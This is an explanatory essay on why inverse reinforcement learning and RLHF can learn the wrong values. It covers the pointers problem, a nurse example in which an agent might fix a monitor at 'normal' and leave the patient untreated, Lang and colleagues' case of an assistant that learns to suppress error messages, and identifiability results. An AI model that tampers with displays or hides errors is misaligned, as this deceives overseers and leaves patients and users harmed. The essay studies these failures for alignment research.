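In the comment, Steiner asserts without proof that a model can predict well and still get values wrong. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proved this for a simple case with a short derivation in the discussion under his essay *The Pointers Problem*. The essay is about what, if anything, the latent variables in a person's model correspond to in the world.

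Take a person who reasons perfectly and cares about Z, something they never observe directly. U(Z) is how good each value of Z is. The person chooses an action A and then observes O. They want the action with the highest expected U, which they can calculate in two stages. For each observation that might follow, they first average U over what Z might then be:

U′(O, A) = E[U(Z) | O, A]

Then they average the results over the possible observations:

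E[U(Z) | A] = E[U′(O, A) | A]

The two sides of the second equation are always equal, just as averaging a school's class averages, weighted by class size, gives the school's average mark. But U′ depends only on what the person sees and does, not on Z. Someone who cared only about O and A, and valued them as U′ does, would score every action the same as the original person does and would make the same choices.

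In the standard model of noisy choice, the two people would also make the same mistakes equally often, because the probability of each action depends only on the scores of the available actions. Observing their actions therefore can't change the agent's odds between the two accounts, which stay at their prior values.

Wentworth also argues in *The Pointers Problem* that a person may care about the happiness of people they will never meet and can't affect. Because none of their choices depend on this happiness, their choices can't reveal that they care about it. A commenter suggested that donations, votes and lobbying would show how much somebody cares about distant strangers. Wentworth answered that choices contain far too little information for this. If someone with a dollar to give away picks one recipient out of a thousand, an observer learns who came first but not how the other 999 compare.

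### The patient and the monitor

Suppose a nurse assigns a value of 100 to a patient being well and 0 to the patient being unwell. The nurse can't see directly whether the patient is well and relies on a monitor. The patient is well with probability 0.99 when the monitor reads normal and 0.3 when it reads abnormal. For simplicity, these probabilities hold whatever the nurse does. U′ is then 99 for a normal reading and 30 for an abnormal one.

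The monitor currently reads abnormal. If the nurse does nothing, it will stay that way, which is worth 30 whether we judge by the patient or by the reading. Treatment succeeds 90% of the time, so judged by the patient it scores 90. For the probabilities to be consistent, the monitor must read normal after about 87% of treatments, so judged by the reading treatment scores

0.87 × 99 + 0.13 × 30 ≈ 90.

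An agent that watches the nurse treat a thousand patients with abnormal readings will learn that the nurse strongly prefers treating them to doing nothing, but not whether the nurse cares about the patients or about their readings.

Now give the agent an action the nurse never had. It can fix the display at "normal" and leave the patient untreated.

| | Judged by the patient | Judged by the reading |
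|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Treat the patient | 90 | 90 |
| Fix the display at normal | 30 | 99 |

The derivation does not imply that the agent should fix the display. U′ gives a value to each combination of an observation and one of the nurse's own actions, and the nurse has never fixed a display. To value this new action, the agent has to extend U′ by deciding which known cases the new one resembles. A model that sorts situations by the monitor's reading would group a display fixed at normal with the other normal readings and value it at 99, while a model with a category for the patient's health would group the same situation with the untreated patients and value it at 30. Both models fit the nurse's entire record, so the value the agent assigns depends on which categories it uses.

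Uncertainty offers some protection. An agent that gives equal probability to the two accounts would value fixing the display at 64.5, the average of 30 and 99, and would treat the patient instead. It would prefer to fix the display only if it were more than about 87% confident that the nurse cares about readings. But that confidence comes entirely from its prior, since nothing the nurse does can raise or lower it.

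Now suppose the agent can treat the patient and then fix the display. Doing both scores 90 judged by the patient and 99 judged by the reading. In this one-step example, the agent will do both if it assigns even a tiny probability to the nurse caring about readings. One patient in ten will then still be unwell while the display reads normal.

*The Pointers Problem* opens with a similar but grimmer case. An AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The person ranks a world low if its pictures show mass graves, but can't rank a world lower for a genocide that its pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides to stay out of the news.

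Fixing the display is an example of what Emmons and colleagues call observation interference, which means giving the person less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have given. Interference alone doesn't show that an agent has the wrong values. Emmons and colleagues proved that even an assistant with exactly the person's reward function must sometimes interfere, for instance because this is its only way to communicate something more important. It can also have reason to hide information from a person who makes more mistakes when they have all of it. A person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs despite the interference. A nurse who knew that the agent fixes displays would stop trusting normal readings, but the nurse in this example has no reason to suspect it.

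### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that does not

Researchers have long known that behaviour doesn't uniquely determine a reward function, and much of this ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity remains under each common model of behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains a reassuring result that Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 for economic models of choice. If the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known, any two reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential.

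A potential assigns a number to each state. The second reward function adds a bonus for moving to a state with a higher number and subtracts a penalty for moving to a lower one. For example, it might add 5 points whenever someone enters the kitchen and subtract 5 whenever they leave. The bonuses and penalties cancel, apart from discounting, which the exact formula accounts for. The agent would learn strange numbers, but its best course of action would be the same.

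The nurse's two possible sets of values are different because the agent should act differently under each. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this kind of ambiguity in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method developers use to train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of outputs. In their model, people see only part of what the AI did and judge it by what they believe happened.

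Let G be the true value of each complete history of events, and let B be a table of the probability the person assigns to each history after each possible observation. The person's choices depend only on the product BG, which is the value they expect after each observation. Suppose another function G′ averages to zero under the person's beliefs whatever they observe, so that BG′ = 0. A person with values G + G′ would then make the same choices as a person with values G. Lang and colleagues proved that, apart from an added constant, every function that fits the choices has the form G + G′. The only other condition is that G′ must come from some reward function over states.

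The nurse's values satisfy the averaging condition. When the monitor reads normal, the two accounts differ by 100 − 99 = 1 if the patient is well and by 0 − 99 = −99 if not, and

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−99) = 0.

When it reads abnormal, they differ by 70 and −30, and 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × (−30) is also zero.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant that can suppress error messages installs graphics software, and the person sees only a log. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so the person's choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the person thinks both kinds are equally likely, values of 10 and 10 fit the choices exactly as well as 110 for success with errors suppressed and −90 for success without suppression. An AI that learned the second pair would have a strong incentive to hide errors, even though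 its model of what the person can see is correct.

Lang and colleagues tested this on four small cases with a simulated person. Standard RLHF learned the wrong behaviour in all four. A version that accounted for what the person could see learned the right behaviour in three, though the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, it still hid errors, as their theory predicted it might.

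The ambiguity isn't always present. In another of their installation examples, the person's choices determine the value of every history, up to a constant. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a general test. It calls a model of someone's beliefs complete if any change in their values that leaves their feedback the same also leaves the value of every history the same. Designers could apply this test without knowing what the person values, because the result depends only on the model of the person's beliefs. But they would need an accurate model of those beliefs, and Lang and colleagues point out that people in a complex environment don't have beliefs about the whole state. They suggest modelling people as forming expectations about the features that matter to them, which requires knowing what those features are.

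### Which part of the world is the person?

In the patient example, the agent at least knows it is supposed to help the nurse. The CIRL game also assumes that the agent knows whom to help, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name the person as a player from the start. A real agent receives a stream of data from cameras, microphones and keyboards, and has to work out which part of the physical world is the player called H.

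Suppose the agent receives its instructions through a terminal on a hospital ward. A nurse types the orders, a consultant decides on most of them, and both follow a protocol that an insurer helped to write. The agent could take H to be the nurse, the consultant, the hospital or the insurer, and each choice might let it predict the orders quite well. In *the artificial intentional stance*, Steiner observes that the entire universe determines the agent's inputs. If the agent can model only a small part of the universe, nothing guarantees that this part will match the boundaries of a human being.

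Wentworth asked about the same difficulty in a short forum post, *ISO*. Suppose people point at a group of humans and tell an AI to work out what those humans want. The AI might report that they want friendship, challenge and status, that they want to maximise the number of copies of their DNA, or that they want to minimise physical action, a quantity physicists use to state the laws of motion. The objects in front of the AI can be said to optimise all of these, at different levels of description.

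The DNA answer makes some poor predictions, since many people use contraception. The physical answer is never wrong, because the atoms in a human body always obey the laws of motion. An AI that took minimising action to be what people want would see nothing wrong with killing them, since their atoms would still minimise action after death. In this extreme case of Steiner's argument, the agent predicts perfectly but learns nothing about what to avoid.

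One reply to Wentworth's post was that the programmer normally settles the question. When a system learns to drive from recordings of human drivers, the programmer chooses the data format, the actions and the reward function, and most of the interesting variation in the data comes from the driver's decisions. The system therefore never has to distinguish the driver from the car. But this works because the task is narrow. As another commenter pointed out, Wentworth was asking about systems that try to learn people's long-term preferences, and no programmer can choose in advance every variable those preferences depend on.

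The other main reply was that learning algorithms penalise complexity. Predicting where a car goes by modelling its driver atom by atom would be extremely inefficient, so the algorithm would favour a simpler model. Wentworth answered that enough precise data will outweigh any complexity penalty. For example, if a more complicated model starts with a handicap of 1,000 bits but gains a hundredth of a bit on each observation, it will catch up after 100,000 observations. Wentworth agreed that an atom-level model would need a ridiculous amount of data, but thought that models at other levels, such as genes, might need much less and still not be what people had in mind. Designers could exclude such models from the start, but Wentworth thought this would cause problems of its own.

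Wentworth's answer applies to models that predict slightly better than the human one. If two models predict equally well, as in the patient example, the choice between them depends on the complexity penalty, however much data the agent collects. That penalty could easily favour the wrong model, because "keep the reading normal" is a simpler goal than "keep the patient well".

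## Would more data, a broader prior or active teaching remove the problem?

### More observations

Suppose the agent keeps watching the nurse, who treats patients when their monitors read abnormal. The nurse may care about the patients or about the readings, and both hypotheses give each of the nurse's actions the same probability. Watching even a million actions would therefore leave the odds between the hypotheses unchanged. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* points out, if two reward functions produce the same distribution of data, no method that uses only those data can tell them apart.

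Let p be the agent's probability that the nurse cares about readings. Fixing the display is worth 30 + 69p on average and treatment is worth 90, so the agent fixes the display when p is above 60/69, the 87% threshold given earlier. An agent that starts with p = 0.9 will fix the display on its first day, and would still do so after watching the nurse for ten years.

Real hypotheses rarely tie exactly, but a long record can favour the wrong one. Suppose a nurse cares about patients but is too busy to look up from the monitors, and some patients look pale while their monitors read normal. The agent doesn't know that the nurse is too busy to look up. It assumes that a nurse who cares about patients would leave only half of the pale ones untreated, and that a nurse who cares about readings would leave 95% of them untreated. Each pale patient the nurse leaves untreated then multiplies the odds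 in favour of the readings by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If the agent started with even odds, three such patients would bring p to 0.873, and the agent would fix the display.

More data of the same kind also can't cover situations that never come up. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when the environment stays the same, behaviour doesn't determine the harmless potentials described earlier or the rewards in situations the observed person never reaches. The nurse has never worked with a display that the agent fixed at "normal", so more observations of the nurse's usual work wouldn't reveal the reward in that situation.

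### A prior over every program

To make sure the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, a designer could start with the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Russell's expanding list of hypotheses might approach this prior in the limit. The prior gives each program that outputs predictions a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the program's length in bits. A 20-bit program gets a weight of about one in a million, and each extra bit halves the weight.

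The universal prior predicts extremely well. Suppose the world behaves like some program 10,000 bits long. The prior's forecast is a weighted sum of the forecasts of all programs, and this one has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The prior therefore gives any sequence of observations at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the probability that the true program gives it. If we score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the prior's total score can never be more than 10,000 bits worse than the true program's, even over a trillion observations. No real computer can carry out the full calculation, but an agent that could do so would soon predict the nurse about as well as anyone can.

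This guarantee doesn't cover what the nurse values. If two programs give every observation the same probability, more data never changes the odds between them, so the shorter one stays more probable. In the patient example, the agent fixes the display once the odds in favour of the readings pass 60 to 9. Each bit saved doubles a program's odds, so if each hypothesis corresponds to one program, the agent fixes the display when the program about readings is just three bits shorter than the program about patients. The odds are then 8 to 1, and p is 0.89.

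A three-bit difference is tiny and could depend on which programming language the designer used to measure the programs' lengths. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that switching languages changes the lengths by at most a constant, but that this constant can be arbitrarily large. So one language could produce an agent that treats patients and another an agent that fixes displays, even though both would make the same predictions about the nurse.

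The universal prior also does not particularly favour programs that use human categories. Thinking in terms of people and their wishes saves an enormous amount of calculation, but the universal prior penalises only a program's length, not its running time. A program that simulates every atom on the ward therefore incurs no penalty for the extra calculation. This supports Steiner's warning to Shah about universal priors.

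Even a program that models the nurse as a person may have no part labelled "what the nurse wants", because it only has to predict what the nurse will do. Before a CIRL agent can act on the nurse's behalf, someone has to decide which part of the program describes the nurse's goals and which describes how the nurse pursues them.

### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann showed how hard this is by imagining an agent that already knows what a person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn from watching. The agent tries to explain the person's behaviour with a reward function and a planner, which turns the person's goals into actions and includes all of their biases and mistakes.

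Any reward function can fit the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour anyway. Preferring simple explanations, the usual way to rule out absurd ones, doesn't help here because the absurd ones are among the simplest. For example, the nurse might want nothing and act this way regardless, might want to do exactly what they do at every moment and never make a mistake, or might want the opposite and get every choice wrong.

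Each of these explanations consists of a description of the nurse's behaviour plus a few lines of code. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these.

The explanation that people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of each of the person's biases. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and mistakes would have to include such details. It would also have to adopt one view of what is rational where people disagree, and behaviour alone can't settle those disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, not a theorem.

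An agent provably can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. Suppose one explanation of a nurse's behavior is that she wants patients to be well and usually chooses the best treatment, and another is that she wants them to be unwell and is terrible at making them so. Turning the first explanation into the second takes only two minus signs, so they are almost equally simple. If an agent gave them equal weight and considered nothing else, their rewards would cancel out, leaving every action with an average reward of zero and the agent with no reason to help anyone. Taking running time into account doesn't rule out such absurd explanations either.

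The usual CIRL agent avoids this particular problem because its designers have it assume a single planner, such as one that tends to choose better actions but makes some random errors. But then it will misread people who don't behave like that planner, as it misread the busy nurse.

Steiner's problem would remain even if the agent had the right planner. In the original patient example, the agent knows how the nurse makes decisions but can't tell whether the nurse's goal is about patients or readings. Armstrong and Mindermann's agent, by contrast, shares a set of states with the person but can't separate the person's goals from the person's mistakes.

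### Assumptions about people

The best reply is that people infer what others want from their behavior every day. Two visitors who watched the nurse for an hour would both reject the idea that the nurse wants patients to suffer and keeps failing to make them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they make mistakes, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They hope that designers could build a small set of these "normative assumptions" into an agent and let it learn the rest from data.

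Even weak assumptions would help. If the agent assumes that people usually choose what is better for them by their own standards, it can dismiss the hypothesis that the nurse gets everything wrong. The agent also doesn't have to be sure that the nurse cares about patients, as long as p stays below 0.87.

Economists have relied on such assumptions for decades. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) compare IRL with the economic methods that estimate people's preferences from their choices. They count 321 unknown numbers for the person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor in a problem with 10 states and 3 actions, but complete knowledge of the person's behaviour supplies only 20 numbers.

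Researchers fill this gap by assuming values for some of the unknowns. In a study of professional tennis, they assumed that servers get a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, which let them estimate what the servers believed about their chances with different serves. In a study of people reading serial fiction, they assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero.

This can work very well. In one case Rawat and Rust describe, researchers fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. In another, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. But if one of the assumptions is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still fail when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust conclude that strong assumptions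 are unavoidable and hard to check.

In all of these studies, the researchers also chose the categories. They knew that tennis players care about winning games and that travellers care about time, distance and safety. A designer could tell an agent that nurses care more about patients than about readings, but only if the agent's model contains patients. Assuming the nurse is rational does not help, because a nurse who cares about readings is just as rational as one who cares about patients.

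Examining the person's thinking presents the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite reward functions. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that Bob will probably lose, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. An observer could tell these apart by checking whether her decision depends on the cards or on Bob's manner, but would first have to know which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob.

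### Asking the nurse

So far the agent has only watched. CIRL also lets it ask, and in the patient example this works very quickly.

Suppose the agent asks, "Should I set this display to normal and leave the patient untreated?" and the nurse gives the answer that matches their values 95% of the time. A "no" is then 19 times as likely from a nurse who cares about patients as from one who cares about readings. If the agent was 99% sure that the nurse cares about readings, a "no" would lower its confidence to 84%, which is low enough for it to treat the patient. A second, independent "no" would lower its confidence to 22%.

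The agent also has a good reason to ask. If the nurse's answer were perfectly reliable, the agent could fix the display when that is worth 99 and treat the patient otherwise. This policy is worth 90 + 9p on average, or 98.1 at p = 0.9. Fixing the display without asking is worth 92.1, so the answer is worth 6 points, surely enough to justify a few seconds of the nurse's time.

For practical purposes, one question is therefore enough to decide between these two hypotheses, but both could be wrong. Suppose the agent asks about treating the patient and then tampering with the display. This is worth 99 to a nurse who cares only about readings and 90 to a nurse who cares only about patients, the same as treatment alone, so neither would mind. A real nurse would strongly object, because the ward needs a working monitor tomorrow. An alert agent could infer from the objection that its hypotheses are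 missing something, but not what is missing.

### Different tasks

Watching people in different circumstances can also help. Suppose the displays on a ward are stuck at "normal" and everyone knows it. A nurse who cares about patients will go round and examine them, but one who cares about readings will have nothing to do, because the readings are already normal. The agent could learn more about what the nurses value from one shift there than from ten years on the original ward.

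Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learns a person's reward function over a series of tasks. The person's reward function stays the same across tasks, and each task adds its own reward, which the agent knows. If the agent can choose the tasks, it can identify the person's reward function very quickly.

Their method is a binary search. Each state has an unknown value between −1 and 1, and in each state the person can either stay or leave for a reference state worth zero. If the person stays, the state is worth at least zero. The agent then subtracts 0.5 from that state's reward and observes the person again. If the person still stays, the state is worth at least 0.5. Each demonstration halves the remaining range for every state at once, so after seven demonstrations the agent knows all the values to within 0.01, however many states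 there are.

In real life the agent usually can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues also considered an agent that proposes a plan for whatever task comes along. If the plan is clearly worse than what the person would have done, the person shows the agent the best plan. For a reward function with 10 unknown quantities, their formula allows at most about 1,065 mistakes that each lose more than 0.1, even if an adversary picks an endless series of tasks. The agent may never fully identify the reward function, but it will eventually stop making mistakes that large.

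This guarantee depends on the person noticing the mistakes. Amin and colleagues write that if the person fails to recognise a bad plan as bad, "arguably it should not be treated as a mistake". This seems reasonable for parking a car, but not for the agent on the ward. If the nurse approves a plan because the display will show normal readings, the plan does not count as a mistake, even though the patient is still ill.

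Later work supports the case for variety. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous when the differences between possible reward functions appear only in other environments. Their teaching method picks the most informative environments, then the demonstrations, comparisons or corrections to give in each. In tests on simple grid worlds, agents taught this way did better in new environments than agents given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner's behaviour creates different environments for the agent it is observing, and the learner tries to learn only the part of the reward function that matters for their interaction.

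Without this variety, theory can guarantee little. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, shows that under the standard models of behaviour, the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the agent uses the reward function in the same environment where it learned it. But if the transition probabilities change even slightly, a reward function that fitted the person's behaviour perfectly may be as wrong as possible.

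A slight change in probabilities can do a lot of damage. Suppose a button leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and the person doesn't care about either. A reward function that gives A +1,000 and B −1,000 fits this person's behaviour, because the two values average to zero. Now suppose the agent finds a button that leads to A 51% of the time. The learned reward function values pressing it at 20, or at 20,000 if the two values are a million instead of a thousand. Skalse and Abate describe the worst case among all the reward functions that fit, and a sensible prior might make such extreme values unlikely.

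They also worked out which false assumptions about people an agent can safely make. An agent that assumes people choose noisily can be wrong about the amount of noise and still rank policies correctly. If it is slightly wrong about the transition probabilities or about how much people discount the future, its learned reward function can be badly wrong. An agent that assumes people always act optimally has no protection against any error in that assumption.

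All of these results assume that the categories are given. Amin and colleagues give every task the same set of states, and Larian and colleagues give the teacher and the learner the same list of features. Skalse and Abate note that IRL generally requires assuming the states and actions are known.

In the patient example, if the agent's states record both the patient's health and the monitor's reading, the agent can choose tasks in which the two differ and quickly find out which one the nurse cares about. But if its states record only the reading, the binary search will give it very precise values for "normal" and "abnormal" after seven demonstrations. Nothing in the demonstrations will look inconsistent, because the nurse also goes by the monitor.

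### Distinctions the agent does not draw

An agent can only ask about a difference that its model represents. The picture-ranking example in *The Pointers Problem* illustrates this difficulty. Suppose two worlds are identical except that one contains a hidden genocide, and only one in 10,000 pictures from that world would show any sign of it. If the AI shows a person 50 random pictures from that world, the person has about a 0.5% chance of seeing a sign. If they see none, they will probably rank the two worlds equally, and the AI will record that the difference between them doesn't matter.

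The AI could easily fix this by including a picture of the killings, but it has no reason to do so unless it already suspects that they matter. An agent values a question by how much the answer could improve its plans. If every hypothesis it considers treats the two worlds alike, no answer could change its plans, so it sees no value in asking. The agent may therefore never ask about the killings, even if it is very uncertain about what people want and asks thousands of other sensible questions.

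Wentworth also considers having the person rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures. This would work if the person could foresee everything each action would lead to. Real people can't, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world. Genetic engineering, Wentworth's example, might have made no sense to a premodern thinker. So the person's categories also limit what the agent can learn.

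People can bring up the genocide without waiting to be asked, and the CIRL game also allows the person to teach unprompted. But within the game, the person can only point to one of the values of θ that the agent already considers. In the office-supply example, a person can teach the robot any preference between paperclips and staples, but can't use them to tell it that the noise of the machine is keeping them awake. A real person could say so, but that helps only if the agent can connect "noise" and "awake" to something in its own model.

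An agent that doesn't know what to ask could still be careful. Shah describes inverse reward design, in which an agent treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence about what they want. Suppose they wrote it for a place with dirt, grass and gold, and the agent later comes across lava. Any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the original place, so the agent stays uncertain about that value. If it also plans for the worst, it avoids the lava. It would avoid harmless new things too, but that may be worth it.

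The same caution could protect the patient. At worst, fixing the display is worth 30 and treatment is worth 90, so an agent that plans for the worst would choose treatment unless p is exactly 1. But the agent has to notice that a fixed display is new. An agent that sorts situations by the monitor's reading has already seen thousands of normal readings, and would treat this as one more.

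## What does an agent infer when it assumes that people see the world as it does?

People often act on a mistaken picture of the world, and an agent that doesn't allow for this will misread what they want. Suppose a doctor in the 1840s believes that foul air causes disease. After examining a corpse, the doctor goes to deliver a baby, opens the windows to let in fresh air, and doesn't wash their hands. An agent is watching, and its model of the ward has bacteria but no category for foul air. According to this model, the doctor is carrying a deadly infection to the mother and could prevent it with soap and water.

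### Two ways to set up the learning

A designer can have the agent learn the doctor's values in either the doctor's ontology or the agent's own. To use the doctor's ontology, the agent needs a joint prior over ontologies and reward functions. Each hypothesis then combines a way of dividing up the world with values stated in those terms. One hypothesis might be that the doctor thinks in terms of foul and fresh air and wants the mother to live. If the agent uses its own ontology, it assumes that the doctor's values are about bacteria and the other things in its model, and it only has to learn the reward function.

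Standard IRL has a single set of states, which it implicitly takes from the agent's ontology. The agent can then explain the doctor's unwashed hands only as indifference to infecting the mother or as a mistake.

This doctor makes the same mistake every time, whereas most models of behaviour treat mistakes as random. More observations would only make the agent more confident of the wrong answer, as with the nurse who was too busy to look up from the monitors.

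A better model of mistakes could prevent this, but it would have to predict that the doctor never washes after an autopsy, always opens the windows, and worries about the smell from the drains. The obvious way to predict all three is to assume that the doctor believes in foul air. The model of mistakes then contains the doctor's ontology, so the designer still has to model that ontology despite leaving it out of the values. If the model of mistakes leaves it out too, the agent learns the wrong values.

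Learning in the doctor's ontology also has drawbacks. The agent has to infer both beliefs and values from the same behaviour, and several combinations may fit. If it learns that the doctor wants fresh air around the patient, it still has the separate problem of restating that value in terms of bacteria.

### The bakery in the courtyard

Rane and colleagues, who gave the example of the pedestrian in the bike lane, built an observer that infers a person's values and their picture of the world together. They took the cognitive science idea of a construal, the simplified picture of a situation that a person plans with. Simplifying saves effort, but people sometimes leave out a detail that matters.

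In the main example, Alice wants coffee. She would much rather go to a small bakery that sells her favourite pastry than to a fast-food place where she would have to queue and overpay. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked. So she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

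A standard IRL observer takes the true transition probabilities T as given and infers only the reward function R. The new observer uses the path ζ that someone took to infer R together with T̃, the transition probabilities in the person's construal:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

The first term on the right is the probability that someone with reward function R would take this path if they planned as though the world worked according to T̃. Standard IRL is the special case where the observer is certain that T̃ = T.

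Rane and colleagues tested both observers on simulated people walking through mazes. Each maze has a pink goal, a yellow goal and several blue blocks, each three squares by three. People can't walk through the dark blue squares, but they can walk through the light blue ones, called notches. Some of the simulated people know about the notches, and others treat every block as solid. People of each kind prefer either the pink or the yellow goal, which gives four scenarios, and the observers saw three mazes in each.

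In the hard scenario, a person prefers pink and doesn't know about notches. In one maze, the person walks around the blocks to the pink goal. In the other two, blocks completely surround the pink goal, so the person settles for yellow. The standard observer confidently concluded that the person prefers yellow, while the joint observer correctly inferred pink. When the person did know about notches, the two observers did equally well.

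A simplified version of the calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that when both goals seem reachable, people go to their favourite 90% of the time, and that when only one seems reachable, they always go there. The probability of one visit to pink and two to yellow is then:

| | Knows about notches | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
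| Prefers yellow | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The standard observer considers only the "knows about notches" column, which favours yellow by 9 to 1. The joint observer considers both columns. If it starts with equal probabilities for all four cases, it favours pink by about 5 to 1. The observers in the experiment also used the routes, which help because someone who walks around a notch probably doesn't know about it.

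The joint observer gets this right only because of the maze where the person could reach pink. If blocks had surrounded pink in all three mazes, a person who didn't know about notches would have gone to yellow every time, whatever they preferred. The standard observer would then have favoured yellow by 729 to 1, while the joint observer would have given yellow a 63% probability. The joint observer would still favour the wrong colour, but it would be unsure, which matters if an agent lets people switch it off only while it is uncertain.

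Rane and colleagues then gave the same task to 100 people. The participants watched replays of the paths and answered true-or-false questions about whether the person realised they could walk through notches and whether they preferred pink to yellow. In the hard scenario, 70% of participants allowed for what the person had failed to notice and correctly said that the person preferred pink. The other 30% made the same mistake as the standard observer. In the other three scenarios, 98% or 99% were right about the preference.

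Across the scenarios, the participants' judgements about preferences correlated at 0.97 with the joint observer's and 0.76 with the standard observer's. Each correlation is based on only four scenarios, which is too few to show that the difference is real. The hard scenario is better evidence, because there the standard observer was confident of an answer that most participants rejected. But the experimenters also helped the participants by asking whether the person knew about notches, which pointed out what the person might have missed.

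### How much the observer can lose

To work out how much an observer could lose by ignoring construals, Rane and colleagues use a theorem from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. It gives an upper limit:

loss ≤ γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · d

Here γ is the discount factor, |R|max is the largest reward or penalty in a single step, and d measures how far the person's picture is from the truth. For each state and action, we add up the absolute differences between the true and imagined probabilities of every next state, and d is the largest of these totals. For example, if a step always succeeds but the person thinks it fails 5% of the time, the probabilities of success and failure are each off by 0.05, so d is 0.1.

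With a discount factor of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the limit is

0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9.

The maximum total reward is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the theorem does not rule out the observer losing almost all of it through a mistake of five percentage points.

For larger mistakes, the limit is too high to be informative. A person who doesn't know about notches thinks that a move that always works is impossible, so d is 2 and the limit is 180. But even an observer that got the worst possible reward at every step instead of the best would lose only 20. A discount factor closer to 1 also makes the limit too high. At 0.99 and with d at 0.1, the limit is 990, while the highest possible total reward is 100.

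Actual losses can be much smaller than the limit. In an example from Viano and colleagues, an expert chooses between an action that leads to a good state, worth 1 at every later step, and one that leads to a bad state, worth −1. In the expert's world, the first action fails 5% of the time and leads to the bad state. In the learner's world, it never fails. The learner tries to match how often the expert ends up in each state, so it treats the expert's accidents as intended and deliberately goes to the bad state 5% of the time.

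The learner loses 0.9, a tenth of the limit. Viano and colleagues call their limit tight, but this example shows only that losses can grow in proportion to d. The theorem also concerns an expert who actually acts in a different environment from the learner, such as someone driving another car. It applies only loosely to Alice, who walks through the same city as her observer but is wrong about it.

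Viano and colleagues also propose a remedy, in which the learner plans as if an opponent sometimes took control and made the worst possible move. In the example, an opponent that takes control 5% of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad state, so the learner always aims for the good state and loses nothing. Designers need only a rough idea of how different the expert's world is from the learner's. In tests on small grids, the method did better than standard IRL when the two worlds differed a lot, and sometimes slightly worse when they hardly differed.

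### Learning what someone believes

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) inferred people's mistaken beliefs from how they played a video game. They assumed that actions that look poor in the real world may be close to the best ones in the world as the person imagines it. Their algorithm first uses a person's actions in tasks with known goals to estimate the transition probabilities that would make those actions sensible. It can then treat these probabilities as the person's beliefs when inferring their goal in a new task.

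Many sets of beliefs usually fit the same behaviour. With data from only one task, any behaviour can be explained by assuming that the person thinks every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues reduced this problem by using several tasks, since one set of beliefs then has to explain the person's behaviour in all of them. They also tried assuming that people expect only outcomes that some action could really produce.

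Twelve people played Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense if the game ran more slowly. It then inferred where each player expected an action to take the craft, and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, the players landed successfully much more often and crashed less. Their average rating of whether the game carried out their intended actions was 5.25 out of 7 with help and 2.75 without it.

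The assistance worked, but this doesn't prove that the algorithm had found the players' beliefs, since nobody knows what they believed. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the true rules and still plan with simpler ones because the true rules take too much thought. The difference between misunderstanding the rules and simplifying them would matter to an agent deciding whether to explain the physics to players or give them more time.

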